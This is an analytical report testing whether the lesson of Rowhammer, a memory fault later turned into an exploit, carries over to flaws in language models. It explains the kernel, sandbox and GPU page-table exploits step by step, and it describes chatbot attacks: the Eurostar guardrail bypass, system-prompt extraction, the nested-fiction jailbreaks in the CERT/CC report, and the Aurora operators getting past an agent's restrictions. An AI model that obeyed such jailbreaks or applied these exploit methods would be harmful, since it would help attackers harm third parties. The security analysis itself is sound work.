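# Where the comparison between hardware fault exploits and machine learning flaws breaks down

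## How a memory defect became an attack, and the argument built on it

Rowhammer is a defect in which a program that reads one row of a memory chip very many times changes bits in neighbouring rows. The industry knew of the effect by 2012 at the latest, and chip makers appear to have treated it as a reliability problem. In 2015 two security researchers used it to give a program with no special rights complete control of a computer. AI models also behave strangely in many small ways that developers put down to unreliability, and some people now argue that part of this behaviour may prove as useful to an attacker as Rowhammer did. Critics answer that the Rowhammer attack depended on conditions that much of this behaviour does not meet.

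In this report, a *fault* occurs when a component departs from its specified behaviour, such as when a memory bit changes although nothing has written to it. An *exploit* is a procedure for using a flaw to gain access or cause an effect without permission. Rowhammer existed as a fault for years before anyone outside the industry had an exploit for it.

### How memory holds a bit and loses it

Nearly every computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as its main memory. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs published *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, the first public study of how common the defect was in DRAM. A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds an electric charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to a wire. The cell represents a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the capacitor is full or empty.

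Cells sit in a grid, with a wire called the wordline running along each row. To open, or activate, a row, the chip raises the wordline's voltage, which empties every capacitor in the row into a strip of circuits called the row buffer. This destroys what the cells held, so the row buffer immediately writes the charge back. Later reads of the row come from the buffer until the chip closes the row to open another. Rows that share a row buffer form a bank. A typical 2-gigabyte memory of the time had eight banks of about 32,000 rows each.

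The capacitors in DRAM cells leak charge. The standard for DDR3, the generation then in use, guarantees that a cell will keep its value for at least 64 milliseconds, so the memory controller refreshes every row once in that time. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it, because in both cases the circuits read the fading charge and restore it to full strength.

Each time a row opens and closes, the voltage on its wordline swings, and in a densely packed chip these swings make some cells in adjacent rows leak charge faster. A few hundred thousand swings within one refresh period can drain a susceptible cell so far that the chip misreads it, and the next refresh then restores the wrong value. Kim and colleagues could not determine the exact physical cause without taking chips apart, but they proposed three candidates, including electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wordlines.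 Manufacturers later confirmed all three as possible causes.

To produce this effect, a program must clear the processor's cache after each read, because the cache keeps recently read data and the next read would otherwise not reach the memory chip. The program must also alternate between two rows of the same bank, because repeated reads of a single row come from the row buffer and open the row only once. Kim and colleagues tested this with a short program that alternated between two rows. It flipped between 16,000 and 23,000 bits on each of three Intel machines and 59 on an AMD machine, while a control program that read one address repeatedly flipped none. Both programs used only instructions that an ordinary user may run.

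To find out how common the defect was, the group tested 129 memory modules (the sticks that plug into a computer) from three large manufacturers and found errors in 110. Most of the error-free modules were old. Every module made in 2012 or 2013 failed, which suggests that miniaturisation caused the problem. Of three modules the group studied closely, the most sensitive produced an error after only 139,000 openings of a row, about an eighth of the number the test equipment could perform in one refresh period. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 was susceptible.

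Those figures describe the physical defect under conditions well suited to finding it, and a real attacker has a harder time. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, point out that the 2014 tests drove the memory with special hardware, so software may be able to attack fewer than 85 percent of modules. They gave volunteers a fully automatic test, often on USB sticks handed out at conferences, and collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers between December 2024 and June 2025. Bits flipped in 126 of the sets, or 12.5 percent. Part of the gap comes from the tools, because in more than half of the sets the software could not work out how the machine assigns addresses to rows, and most hammering programs need that information to target the right rows. Heckel and colleagues consider 10 to 20 percent of systems enough to interest attackers, and think better tools could raise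 the share to between 20 and 40 percent.

The problem persists in newer memory. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reported that researchers from ETH Zürich and Google had reliably flipped bits in SK Hynix DDR5 memory and built complete attacks despite the chips' built-in error correction. In *ScaleDisturb*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the disturbance as still exploitable from software and growing worse with each denser generation of memory.

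Rowhammer, an electrical fault in memory, became a security problem because it breaks two rules that all other software relies on. As Kim and colleagues stated them, reading memory should not change data at any address, and writing should change only the address written to. Different rows usually belong to different programs, so a program could damage another's data simply by reading its own. The group believed that with some engineering effort somebody could turn their test program into an attack, perhaps one that hijacked the whole system, but they left that work to others.

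### The 2015 exploit

The next year, Seaborn and Dullien showed how to exploit the defect in a post on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. Their main exploit gives an ordinary Linux program control of all physical memory. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how an operating system keeps programs apart.

Each program uses its own memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables that the kernel (the core of the operating system) writes and maintains. Memory is divided into pages of 4 kilobytes, and a *page table entry* maps one of a program's pages to a physical page by storing the physical page's number. A program can reach only the pages its entries point to, and these do not include the page tables themselves. If a program could edit its own page tables, it could point an entry at any physical page, including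 the kernel's, and would no longer be confined to its own memory.

The program first obtains a large block of memory, hammers random pairs of addresses in it, and looks for bits that have changed. The attack needs a flip at a position that holds part of the page number in a 64-bit page table entry. A flip in the lowest bit of that number leads to a different page that exists, but changing the highest bit from 0 to 1 gives a number too large for the machine's memory, so the program skips flips in that position. Later researchers call this method of choosing a flip in advance *templating*. It works because a cell that has flipped once tends to flip again.

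The program next fills memory with page tables. It isn't allowed to write them itself, but it can make the kernel write them by creating a shared file and having the kernel map that file into the program's address space tens of thousands of times. Every 2 megabytes of mapped addresses needs its own page table, so the tables soon take up most of physical memory while the file stays small. On the test machine, filling 3 gigabytes took about three seconds. Partway through, the program releases the page that contains the flippable bit, and the kernel will very probably reuse that page for one of the new tables.

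Before all this, the program scrambles the order in which the kernel allocates physical pages. A flip in a low bit only makes an entry point to a nearby page, so if the shared file's pages were side by side, the entry would probably just point to another page of the same file.

The program then hammers the chosen rows again. If the bit flips, the page number in one entry changes, and an address that used to lead to the shared file now leads somewhere else, probably to another of the program's own page tables, since these occupy most of memory. The program cannot observe the flip, so it scans its addresses for one where the marker it had put at the start of every page of the file is missing. If all the markers are in place, the attempt has failed and the program can try again.

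A missing marker means that the program has gained access to a page it should not be able to reach. The program checks that the contents look like a page table, writes an entry there, and scans again to find which of its addresses that entry controls. It can then point that address at any physical page, which lets it read and write all of memory. Seaborn and Dullien used this access to overwrite the first instructions of ping, a network tool that Linux runs with administrator rights. Running the altered tool gave them those rights.

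The demonstration had limits. It ran on a lightly loaded machine, outside any sandbox, and its last step relied on a Linux feature, withdrawn in later versions, that showed physical addresses to ordinary users. The pair tested 29 laptops and found bit flips in 15, but warned that the sample was too small to represent laptops in general. A few desktop machines showed none, possibly because their memory could correct errors.

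They built a second exploit, against Native Client, a sandbox that let the Chrome browser run machine code after checking that every instruction was safe. The check was reliable only if the code did not change afterward. The attacking program could read its own code and see each flip as it happened, so it hammered at random until a flip turned a safe jump into an unsafe one. The exploit could use 13 percent of the possible flips in the targeted instructions.

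Dozens of attacks followed, including some by one virtual machine on another in the same server and some by phone apps without any permissions. More recently, researchers have flipped bits in the memory of graphics processors. In their retrospective *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim (2019), who also co-wrote the 2014 study, call the defect a prime example, and perhaps the first, of a circuit failure that caused a practical and widespread security hole.

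Security researchers knew long before the Rowhammer exploit that flipped bits could be useful. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper by Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel that used random memory errors to break out of a Java virtual machine. Memory engineers knew that hammering memory could flip bits, and Intel had filed patent applications on remedies. The usual short history, in which everybody took Rowhammer for a harmless glitch until the exploit came, leaves this out. Public discussion connecting the two pieces of knowledge seems to have been missing. Apart from the 2014 study, Seaborn and Dullien found no public material on Rowhammer that discussed security.

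### Language models and their quirks

The machine learning side of the comparison consists mostly of language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted so that the network predicts how a text continues. The text a user supplies is the *prompt*. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

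A *model quirk* here is any unwanted or surprising behaviour of a trained model, whether or not anyone can profit from it. An invented citation is a quirk, and so is an answer that changes when the user rewords the question. The term also covers behaviour that is plainly useful to an attacker, such as a model's response to *adversarial examples*. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that these are specially prepared inputs that look ordinary to people but that a model classifies in a radically different way. An attacker could use one to make a camera system misidentify an object. Everyone in this debate can therefore accept that some quirks are exploitable. The dispute is over the other quirks and how much we can learn about them from Rowhammer.

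### The argument from Rowhammer

People seldom spell the argument out. With its steps separated it runs roughly as follows.

1. Rowhammer was a fault that the industry treated as a matter of reliability.
2. Researchers then turned it into a means of taking over computers. The fault had not changed in the meantime; somebody had looked for a use for it.
3. So when people file a flaw under reliability, that is poor evidence that nobody can exploit it.
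4. Trained models have many quirks that people now file under unreliability.
5. The label is no better as evidence for models than it was for memory chips.

The first three steps are close to what Seaborn and Dullien concluded, that "issues that are thought to be “only” reliability issues often have significant security implications". They were writing about hardware and software, however, and the last two steps come from those who extend the lesson. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, offers a general reason for extending it, which is that thinking about AI safety has much in common with thinking about computer security. Just as security engineers face adversaries who will seek out any gap in a defence, designers of advanced AI face a system that may pursue its objective in ways they did not foresee. There is also a practical reason to take step 5 seriously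 now. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) observes that a voice assistant's misreading of a request used to be merely annoying, whereas the code around today's models gives them access to browsers, command lines and financial services.

People can draw two conclusions from this argument, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The *weak conclusion* is that nobody should dismiss a quirk merely because it looks like unreliability. The *strong conclusion* is that we should expect quirks to become exploits.

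The weak conclusion denies the rule that a flaw is safe to ignore if it looks like mere unreliability, so a single good case is nearly enough to support it. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on the habits of thought behind hacking, gives the general principle that even one anomaly, trivial in itself, can show that the everyday picture of a system is fundamentally wrong. With Rowhammer, the everyday picture was that memory changes only when something writes to it. One of the essay's examples is the damaged rubber seals that NASA's managers tolerated before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. No attacker was involved there, so an anomaly can deserve attention, and can kill people, without ever becoming an exploit.

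The strong conclusion asks for more. It is a claim about frequency, and a single case cannot supply a frequency, least of all a case that became famous because the attack worked. Researchers do not write retrospectives about a memory error that only ever crashed machines. "Often", in the sentence from Seaborn and Dullien, rests on the experience of people who hunt for exploitable bugs, which is real evidence about software but leaves the ordinary bugs uncounted. To get from Rowhammer to an expectation about AI models, the argument needs a sixth premise:

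6. Model quirks in general share the features that made Rowhammer exploitable.

An attacker does not need every instance of a flaw to be useful. In the Native Client exploit, 87 percent of the possible bit flips were useless, but the attack still worked because the program could keep hammering memory until a useful one occurred. A defender of the strong conclusion can fairly argue that a few exploitable quirks among thousands might likewise be enough to make a model insecure. That is a serious point about the model as a whole, but it gives no reason to expect an exploit from any particular quirk, and it does not establish premise 6.

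### The objection

The objection is to the sixth premise. Critics tend to raise it in parts. One insists that an attacker must be able to run code on the target, another that hardware attacks depend on knowing exactly which bit to change. The full objection has its own three premises and conclusion.

1. The hardware exploits succeeded under three conditions. There was a *trust boundary* to cross, that is, a line in the system across which one party's data or commands must not affect another's without permission. Beyond it lay a *privileged target*, something whose corruption or disclosure gives an attacker powers or information they lacked. And the fault was reproducible, so that the attacker could bring it about again when it mattered.
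2. The conditions were necessary. Without any one of them there would have been no exploit.
3. Many model quirks lack one or more of the conditions, and some lack all three.
4. Rowhammer therefore gives no reason to expect that those quirks will become exploits.

The kernel exploit makes the second premise plausible. If the flipped bit had been in the attacking program's own data, the flip would have gained the program nothing, since it could already write to that bit. If the bit had been in another user's photograph, the flip would have crossed a boundary but corrupted only a pixel. And if the cell had flipped only once, the program could not have put a page table in the right place beforehand. By contrast, when a chatbot gives someone a recipe with the wrong amount of salt, the answer goes to the person who asked for it, grants no privileges, and may well be right on a second attempt.

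The objection does not refute the weak conclusion, even if all its premises are true. Somebody must check a quirk for the three conditions before dismissing it for lacking them, and according to the weak conclusion, that is the attention quirks should get. The objection is a serious challenge to the strong conclusion, but only to the extent that the objection's second and third premises hold for actual AI systems as well as for chatbots that give cooking advice. The second premise could be false if attackers can do without one of the conditions, and the third could become false as developers connect models to private data and to software that acts on their output. The following sections test the premises on both sides, starting with the trust boundary.

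## What a trust boundary is, and why many model quirks cross none

A trust boundary is a point across which one party's data or commands must not affect another's without permission. It requires at least two parties, each with something of its own, such as a region of memory or the power to send mail. At least one must lack permission to access what the other has.

The standard example of a trust boundary is the line between ordinary programs and the kernel. Whenever a program reads or writes an address, the processor checks whether the program may use that page of memory, regardless of what the page contains. A program may fill its own memory with wrong sums or offensive jokes, but it isn't allowed to read even one harmless byte of the kernel's memory.

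Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding whether a reported flaw in Windows needs a security update. It first asks whether the flaw violates a security boundary or a security feature. It defines a boundary as a separation between domains with different levels of trust, but its list of boundaries also includes the separation between users, who may have exactly the same rights. A boundary can therefore exist between two parties even if neither ranks above the other.

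A rule can limit what someone may do without protecting anybody else, so not every rule is a trust boundary. Windows reserves some operations for SYSTEM, an account the operating system uses. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Raymond Chen, 2015) describes a report of a "critical" flaw that let administrators perform one of these operations. Chen dismissed the report because an administrator can already install a service that runs as SYSTEM or open a command prompt as SYSTEM. The rule exists to make accidents less likely. In a 2026 post under the same title, Chen compared a similar report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

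Users want a chatbot's answers to be right and developers want them to be polite, but these are only preferences, because a wrong or rude answer gives nobody access to anything. A content policy restricts what a system may produce no matter who asks, whereas the kernel boundary depends only on who is asking.

Whether a flaw counts as a security problem depends on who can reach it. In its guidance on types of flaw, Microsoft treats exploitable memory corruption as a security issue if users who are not administrators can reach it. If only administrators can, the corruption is "by definition" not a security concern, and Microsoft classes it as a reliability issue. Microsoft applies that label after asking who could gain from the flaw and finding that nobody could. In the argument from Rowhammer, the word "reliability" is used although nobody has asked who could gain.

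It is less clear who decides where the boundaries are. Microsoft treats a Windows component as a boundary only if the company has explicitly named it as one. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* objects to the idea that a boundary exists only when a company commits to defending it. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, would rather companies commit to the boundaries they define, and publicly abandon any that prove indefensible. On either view, somebody has to define a boundary before anyone can cross it, and for chatbots this has often not happened.

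### Bit flips that stay on one side

Brasser, Davi and colleagues (2016) directly tested whether Rowhammer attacks need a boundary by leaving the hardware fault in place and preventing bit flips from crossing the boundary. *CAn't Touch This* describes the attacker's aim as breaking out of "the established trust boundary" by flipping bits in memory that belongs to somebody else. The researchers changed the part of the Linux kernel that allocates physical memory, so that kernel data and ordinary programs' data went to different parts of each memory bank, with at least one unused row between them. A program could still hammer and flip bits, but the flips would land in memory on its own side.

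The group then ran Project Zero's kernel exploit on three vulnerable computers. Without the defence, it succeeded after an average of 11, 42 and 53 attempts. With the defence, it failed in every one of more than 3,000 attempts on each machine, although the memory chips were just as faulty as before. This is good evidence for the objection's second premise, at least for boundaries, since the fault alone was no use to the attacker.

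The prototype protected only the boundary between programs and the kernel. Two programs' data could still lie in neighbouring rows, so one user's program might have corrupted another user's data. The group thought they could extend the method to separate programs or virtual machines, but warned that many small divisions would waste memory.

Four years later, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) broke this separation in *PThammer*. They noticed that defences of this type stop an attacker from reading rows next to the kernel's data, but don't stop the processor from reading them on the attacker's behalf. When a program uses one of its own addresses, the processor may have to fetch the translation from a page table in kernel memory. The processor normally caches recent translations, so the attacking program repeatedly pushed the relevant entries out of the caches to force a new fetch from the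 page tables in memory each time. Those fetches hammered rows inside the protected area and flipped bits in neighbouring page tables.

Zhang and colleagues call this a *confused deputy* attack, in which something with legitimate powers uses them for someone who lacks them. The attack gave an ordinary program control of the kernel on three test machines and defeated every software defence of this kind that the group tried. The attacker still needed a bit flip on the kernel's side of the partition, but caused it indirectly. Brasser and colleagues had drawn the partition around the memory a program could access directly, and had not allowed for the memory it could induce the processor to access.

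### A chatbot alone with its user

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how often the letter *r* occurs in a word and gets the wrong number. As with the badly salted recipe, nobody else's data or commands were involved. Even if the user finds a wording that produces the error every time, it misleads only them. The same is true when a user coaxes a chatbot into speaking like a pirate or declaring its love. The user's session corresponds to the attacking program's own memory, where flipping a bit gains the attacker nothing.

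Some software projects have made the core of this objection their policy. Open WebUI is a program that lets people use language models through a web page. Under the project's *LLM Output Unpredictability*, a report doesn't count as a vulnerability if its only impact is that someone talked a model into producing bad output. It does count if the input leads to a flaw in the program's own code or controls, such as a way around an access check. Open WebUI also limits the model to what the user could already do, so manipulating the model gives the user no new powers.

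The policy excludes more than the objection justifies. The maintainers also exclude cases in which something, such as text in a web page, leads a model to misuse an ability it already has. If a stranger wrote that page, two parties are involved, and the stranger's text affects what happens with the user's permissions. Limiting the model to the user's permissions protects other users but not that user. How often this happens depends on the tools a developer connects to the model, and a bare chatbot has none.

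### The Eurostar dispute

In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published four findings about the chatbot on the website of the train operator Eurostar. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports them in detail and quotes Ross Donald, who did the testing, at length. Other security specialists replied publicly that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. Both sides largely agree about what happened, which makes the case useful for testing the definition.

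The first finding was a flaw in the chatbot's guardrail, a filter that checked messages before they reached the model. The website sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server at every turn, but the server checked only the latest message. So Donald could edit earlier messages in the browser and then send a harmless new one, and the model would receive the edited text as if it had passed the filter.

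Donald used this for the second finding, that the model would reveal its name and its *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's text. Third, the chatbot returned its answers as web code, which the page displayed without cleaning. A user who manipulated an answer could therefore run a script in the chat window, but only in their own. Finally, the server accepted arbitrary labels, such as simple words, for conversations and messages, when it should have required the long identifiers it had issued.

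Donald acknowledged that the attack "did not expose other users' data". One concern was that a script planted by one customer could run in another's browser if the server stored the conversation and replayed it to them. The loose handling of labels might make that possible, but Donald did not try it on other people's conversations. The larger worry was that Eurostar might later let the chatbot handle bookings or personal details.

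Critics replied that a vulnerability requires a crossed boundary and a demonstrated effect, and that the findings showed neither. Getting past a public help bot's filter only lets a user steer the bot with different text, and users can already run scripts in their own browsers. The critics accepted that Eurostar should clean the model's output and check its labels, but considered this ordinary good practice. Eurostar's account supports the critics. A spokesperson said in City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data.

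The critics are right about the findings as demonstrated, though the first did involve a boundary of a kind, because a server should not rely on the browser to confirm that text has passed a check. Donald got unchecked text past the server. This gained almost nothing, because the text reached only a bot that answers questions about trains. A freeloader might have used the bot for other work, at a small but real cost to Eurostar.

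The possible attack on another customer, by contrast, would cross a clear trust boundary, and nobody showed that this boundary was secure. But the weaknesses would have been in how conversations were stored and how web code was displayed, and the model would have been a convenient way to produce the script. That would be an ordinary web attack, so it is poor evidence that model quirks tend to become exploits. Donald's warning about future functions does support the weak conclusion that someone should look at a flaw before dismissing it. Other companies' customer-service bots already had such functions. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that a researcher earned over $50,000 in rewards for testing them, in one case by getting a bot to send a phishing message from its company's own address.

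### Secrets, embarrassments and dangerous help

Extracting a system prompt is a harder case than the miscounted letter, because the user obtains text that belongs to the developer. Whether this crosses a trust boundary depends on whether the developer meant to keep the text from users and had any reason to. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts for its Claude models and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them, so a user who extracts one crosses no boundary. If the prompt contained a password, extracting it would plainly be a breach, though the developer would also have made a mistake by storing a secret where the model could repeat it to anyone.

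A jailbreak that yields only embarrassing text crosses no trust boundary, because the user gains no data or power. A user who gets a company's bot to write an obscene poem could have written the poem without help. The company may suffer if a screenshot spreads, and it has good reason to want its content policy to hold, but the harm comes from the bot's association with the brand.

Jailbreaks that yield dangerous help cannot be dismissed in this way. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) describes how the operators of the Aurora ransomware got past the safety restrictions of an AI agent made by Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, and used it in attacks on seven companies. Only the attackers were talking to the model in their session, and the boundaries that protected the victims were those of their own networks. The case shows that a user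 alone with a model can harm others, but the objection is about trust boundaries, and it applies here only if the refusal that the attackers got around was not one.

### Whether a refusal is a boundary

The programmer Willison (2024) complains that people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definition of prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the developer. Every prompt injection therefore combines text from two parties, whereas a jailbreak needs only a user and a model that has learned to refuse. The only possible second party to a jailbreak is the developer, whose refusal policy the user has evaded.

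*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also known as VU#667211, is a report from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws. In the first jailbreak, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene, then sets a second scene inside it in which the model has no restrictions. In the second, the user asks how the model should *not* answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. The first worked on eight companies' services and the second on seven, with almost the same wording each time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has in effect denied that this makes it a security breach.

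DeepSeek replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The person who reported it had apparently obtained what looked like a system prompt and internal parameters, but DeepSeek said the model had invented them. For DeepSeek, then, an attack crosses the boundary if it reaches the company's real internal data, but not if it only persuades the model to ignore its training. This kind of attack is also harder to verify than a memory attack, because a chatbot may make up the data it reveals. A program that reaches a page table can test whether the table is real by changing an entry and seeing what happens.

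CERT/CC took a middle position, giving the jailbreaks a vulnerability number but calling them "of low severity on their own". It also warned that attackers could use them to get instructions for weapons, phishing or malware. DeepSeek's view is common among companies. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that breaches of traditional security goals were in scope in 91 percent of cases, jailbreaks in 27 percent and false statements by models in 17 percent.

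In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different tasks or targets it works on.
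- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The total determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have received a higher grade, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

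Like Chen's reasoning about administrators, the zero rule depends on what a person can do now that they could not do before. But Chen compares the result with the powers that person already had on the computer, while Anthropic compares it with what is available anywhere. A program that breaks into the kernel crosses a boundary even if it only reads a document that anyone could have downloaded. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that produces the equivalent of that document does not count. Anthropic grades access to capabilities, which it restricts mainly to protect third parties.

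Such a restriction can be called a boundary partly because it can depend on who is asking. Anthropic blocks some work that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits, but expects to do so only until it can limit access to people it trusts. Whether a request is allowed would then depend on the customer, as it does with permissions but not with content policies. Anthropic also uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect and block dangerous requests, and invites researchers to report ways around them. This comes close to the commitment Shostack wants from anyone who declares a boundary.

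Reliability seems to me the wrong test for whether a learned refusal is a boundary, even though the processor applies a fixed rule to every memory access while a model or classifier only estimates whether a request is acceptable.

A trust boundary is a rule about what must not happen, and it still exists when it is poorly defended. Rowhammer showed that attackers could bypass the processor's checks, but no one concluded that the kernel boundary did not exist.

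A better argument against treating refusals as a boundary comes from Microsoft's category of defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but are not boundaries. By default, Microsoft does not issue a security update when someone bypasses one, because the attacker must still break through a real boundary or trick someone. Refusals fit this description quite well, and so does CERT/CC's phrase about low severity. The Aurora attackers still had to break into seven companies after getting past the agent's restrictions. But the remaining defences belonged to the victims, who had no control over how well the agent refused.

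The answer also depends on where the model runs. If people can download a model's weights, as they can with DeepSeek's main models, they can retrain it to stop refusing. Like Chen's administrators, they have already been given everything, so a refusal cannot be a boundary between them and the developer. When a developer keeps the model on its own servers and withholds an ability that users cannot get elsewhere, the refusal does separate two parties, and a jailbreak gives the user a power they lacked. It is reasonable to call that refusal a trust boundary, though a refusal to write an obscene poem is still a content policy.

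This concession supports the strong conclusion less than it may seem to. Developers already treat jailbreaks as attacks, whereas the argument from Rowhammer is about behaviour that people dismiss as unreliability. The nested fiction in VU#667211 is a partial exception. A model's tendency to follow a story too far looks like a quirk, but somebody used it to get past the refusals of eight companies' services. Miscounting letters doesn't get past a refusal, so it would have to cross some other boundary to be useful to an attacker.

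## What a privileged target is, and what a model's error can reach

A privileged target is something that gives an attacker new powers if they corrupt it, such as a page table entry, or new information if they read it, such as a secret key. An exploit has to reach a target like this as well as cross a trust boundary, because most of what lies beyond the boundary is no use to an attacker.

Whether a piece of data is privileged depends on who or what acts on it and what they can do, not on the bits themselves. A page table entry, for example, is a 64-bit number held in the same sort of memory cells as a photograph. It is powerful because the processor goes to whatever physical page the number indicates, without checking how the number got there.

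### How few bit flips are useful

Project Zero's sandbox exploit could use only 13 percent of the possible bit flips in the instructions it attacked. Those instructions force a register, a small store inside the processor, to hold a safe address and then jump to that address. Some flips change which register the jump uses. If the attacker controls the new register, the program can jump anywhere and escape the sandbox. Seaborn and Dullien handled only flips of this type and expected that more work would make others usable, so 13 percent is a minimum.

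They also filled 250 megabytes of memory with copies of the vulnerable instructions, so that a random bit flip was likely to hit one. Such techniques help only if memory holds something worth corrupting, and recent attacks on graphics processors show how much an attack's effect depends on what the flip hits.

### Flipping bits in a model's weights

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They hammered four banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs and found eight flips, all on one card, an RTX A6000.

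They then attacked image-recognition models on that card. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns using one GPU, as customers of a cloud service may. The attacker finds a bit that flips and releases the memory containing it. The memory manager in the test reuses released memory at once, so the victim's program loads part of its model there. The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows. The attack works only if the card's error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC is an optional feature that uses extra stored bits to repair single flips.

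The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, which consists of a sign, a five-bit exponent *e* and a ten-bit fraction *m*. Leaving aside the sign and some special cases, its value is

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Changing the lowest bit of the fraction alters the weight by less than 0.1 percent.

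Lin and colleagues tried four kinds of bit flip on five models. Two kinds hit the top bit of a weight's exponent, and one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent. The other two hit the fraction and lowered no model's accuracy by as much as a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight. An attacker would not need that many, because with one of the damaging kinds, the models had lost over 99 percent of their accuracy on average after eight attempts.

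The attacker gained the power to ruin someone else's model, so the weights were a privileged target. They were a limited one, because ruining the model did not let the attacker read the victim's data or take over the computer. The harm depends on what people use the model for, and a broken photo sorter matters less than a broken system for reading medical scans.

We also learn little about model quirks from this attack, even though it targeted a neural network. The fault was in the memory chip, and any badly wrong weight would have made the software fail in the same way.

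### Flipping bits in a GPU's page tables

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar had suggested GPU page tables as another target. Three attacks on these tables became public in 2026, and all three gave the attacker control of the host, the computer that contains the graphics card.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a party as privileged on a GPU if it can do what NVIDIA's driver can, such as read and write any of the card's memory. A GPU doesn't run programs with administrator privileges, such as ping, that an attacker could overwrite, but it keeps its page tables in its own memory, where hammering might reach them.

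The main difficulty was getting a page table next to the attacker's data. NVIDIA's driver puts page tables in 2-megabyte regions, and the first region is far from anything a user controls. GPUBreach fills this region, which forces the driver to create the next one in ordinary memory. The attacking program cannot detect this directly, so it keeps the card almost full. Creating a region then pushes other data out to the host, which causes a measurable delay. The program uses these delays to predict when the driver will need a new region, and releases the block with the flippable bit just before then.

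Nine of the 34 flips the group found in six banks were usable. Each usable flip took about three hours to find, and the exploit then took 17 seconds on average. The exploit gave an ordinary program access to all of the card's memory, and in one test the program stole the secret key from 44 of another program's 1,000 key exchanges.

In another test, Lin and colleagues disabled a single instruction in a mathematical library that many models use, and the accuracy of five image-recognition models fell to about 0.1 percent. The library contained 5,436 candidate instructions, and 1,000 attempts at disabling one at random, over 24 hours, had found none that damaged all the models. Even an attacker with free access to the memory therefore had to know which instruction to corrupt.

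Hu, Brown and colleagues calculated in *GDDRHammer* how often a bit flip should be usable in their attack. Only 16 of the 128 bits in a page table entry are useful, or 12.5 percent, because flips elsewhere lead to invalid memory or don't move the entry's destination far enough. The hammered rows must also be in a different 2-megabyte block from the page table, since the driver never mixes page tables and user data within a block. Neighbouring rows are on average 768 kilobytes apart, so a block boundary falls between them about 37.5 percent of the time. Multiplying the two percentages gives a worst case of 4.7 percent. In practice, 9.2 percent of flips were usable, because some occurred farther from the hammered rows.

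An attacker who controls a GPU page table can also reach the host's memory. Each entry in the table has a field that indicates whether a page is on the card or in the host, and the attacker only has to change that field. Hu and colleagues reached all of the host's memory in 63.2 seconds on average. Wan, Guo and colleagues gained the same access in *GeForge* by corrupting an entry one level higher, in the directory that lists the page tables, so that it pointed to a forged table. They found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

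Both attacks fail if the computer's input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is on. This hardware limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It is off by default in a computer's basic settings, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, which limits the card to memory that the driver has set aside for it. That memory includes a queue through which parts of the card send messages to the driver. Each message includes a count of its pieces, and the driver copies that many into a space with room for 16. The attacking program changed the count to 17, and the extra piece overwrote addresses that the driver would later write to. The driver then wrote the attacker's values into the kernel's memory, which gave the attacker administrator rights. Lin and colleagues found dozens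 of places where the driver used data from the card without checking it.

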